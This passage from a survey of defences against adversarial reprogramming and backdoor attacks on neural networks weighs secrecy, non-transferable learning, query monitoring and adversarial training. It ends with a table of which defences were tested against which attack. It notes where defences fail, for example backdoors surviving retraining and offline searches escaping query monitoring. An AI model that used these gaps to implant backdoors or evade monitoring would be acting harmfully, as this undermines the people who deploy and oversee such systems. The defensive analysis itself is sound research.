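*AI Product Security* (2023), a guide for developers, recommends keeping the model's parameters secret, updating the model regularly and monitoring it for unusual behaviour, but reports no tests of these measures. Secrecy would at least force an attacker to use black-box methods or a surrogate. An update might break an existing program, but Zheng and colleagues' surrogate attacks suggest that the attacker could adapt the program to the updated network with a few thousand queries.

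Another idea is to train the network to fail at other tasks. In non-transferable learning, the training loss rewards accuracy on the original data and penalises it on data from domains the owner wants to forbid. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) points out that existing studies mostly test the protected model directly on the forbidden data and neglect what happens after someone adapts the model. This is a serious gap for reprogramming, which always adapts the inputs. The owner also has to know in advance which domains to forbid.

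### The cost to legitimate users

Any measure that stops reprogramming also stops people who train visual prompts for good reasons, as Bahng and colleagues did. The two uses differ in the new task and in whether the provider permits it, and a similarity detector cannot measure either.

The stateful detection experiments by Zheng and colleagues, for example, took their eye-disease and skin-lesion tasks from Tsai and colleagues, who had presented them as beneficial uses for hospitals and researchers with little data. The high detection rates therefore also show how often the service would block a medical researcher. A provider could exempt customers who explain their project, but would then need to verify their explanations.

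Defences against reprogramming would also hinder some defences against backdoors. BProm reprograms suspicious networks to find backdoors, and *REFINE* (2025) uses reprogramming to defend against them. Both would be harder to apply to a network that resists reprogramming or a service that blocks repeated queries.

Most of these defences don't help someone who publishes a model's weights. The publisher cannot monitor queries or round scores when users run the model on their own computers, and users can disable random switching. Only defences that change how the network itself responds, such as adversarial training, stay with the weights.

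### Which defences act on which attack

Adversarial training is the only kind of defence in the table below with test results for both attacks. In both cases, the results depend on which changes the training covers.

Most of the other defences apply to only one of the two attacks, because they check for something the other attack does not produce. "Tested" means an experiment measured the defence's effect, "implied" means the effect follows from how the attack works, and "unknown" means neither experiments nor the way the attack works gives a clear answer.

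| Defence | Backdoor attack | Adversarial reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Tested: removes many backdoors, but fails when poisoned and clean examples look alike to the network | Implied: no effect, because there are no poisoned examples |
| Retraining on clean data | Tested: further training can leave the backdoor almost intact; training from scratch on filtered data works much better | Implied: no protection, because clean networks can be reprogrammed |
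| Weight repair | Tested: mixed results, and other patterns may still activate the backdoor | Implied: may break an existing program, but the attacker can train another |
| Adversarial training | Tested: worked on MNIST when the permitted changes included the trigger | Tested: no effect on MNIST in 2018; much lower accuracy on harder tasks in 2025 |
| Input screening | Tested: caught most triggered images in some settings, but missed 87% with a weaker backdoor | Unknown: proposed without measurements; hidden programs make it harder |
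| Query monitoring | Implied: little effect, because one triggered input can be enough | Tested: 68–97% of possible alarms during black-box searches. Implied: cannot see an offline search |
| Output restriction | Implied: no effect, because the attacker needs only the predicted label | Tested in part: label-only attacks worked on text, but a method that copies the service gained nothing from labels alone. Unknown: rounded or noisy scores |
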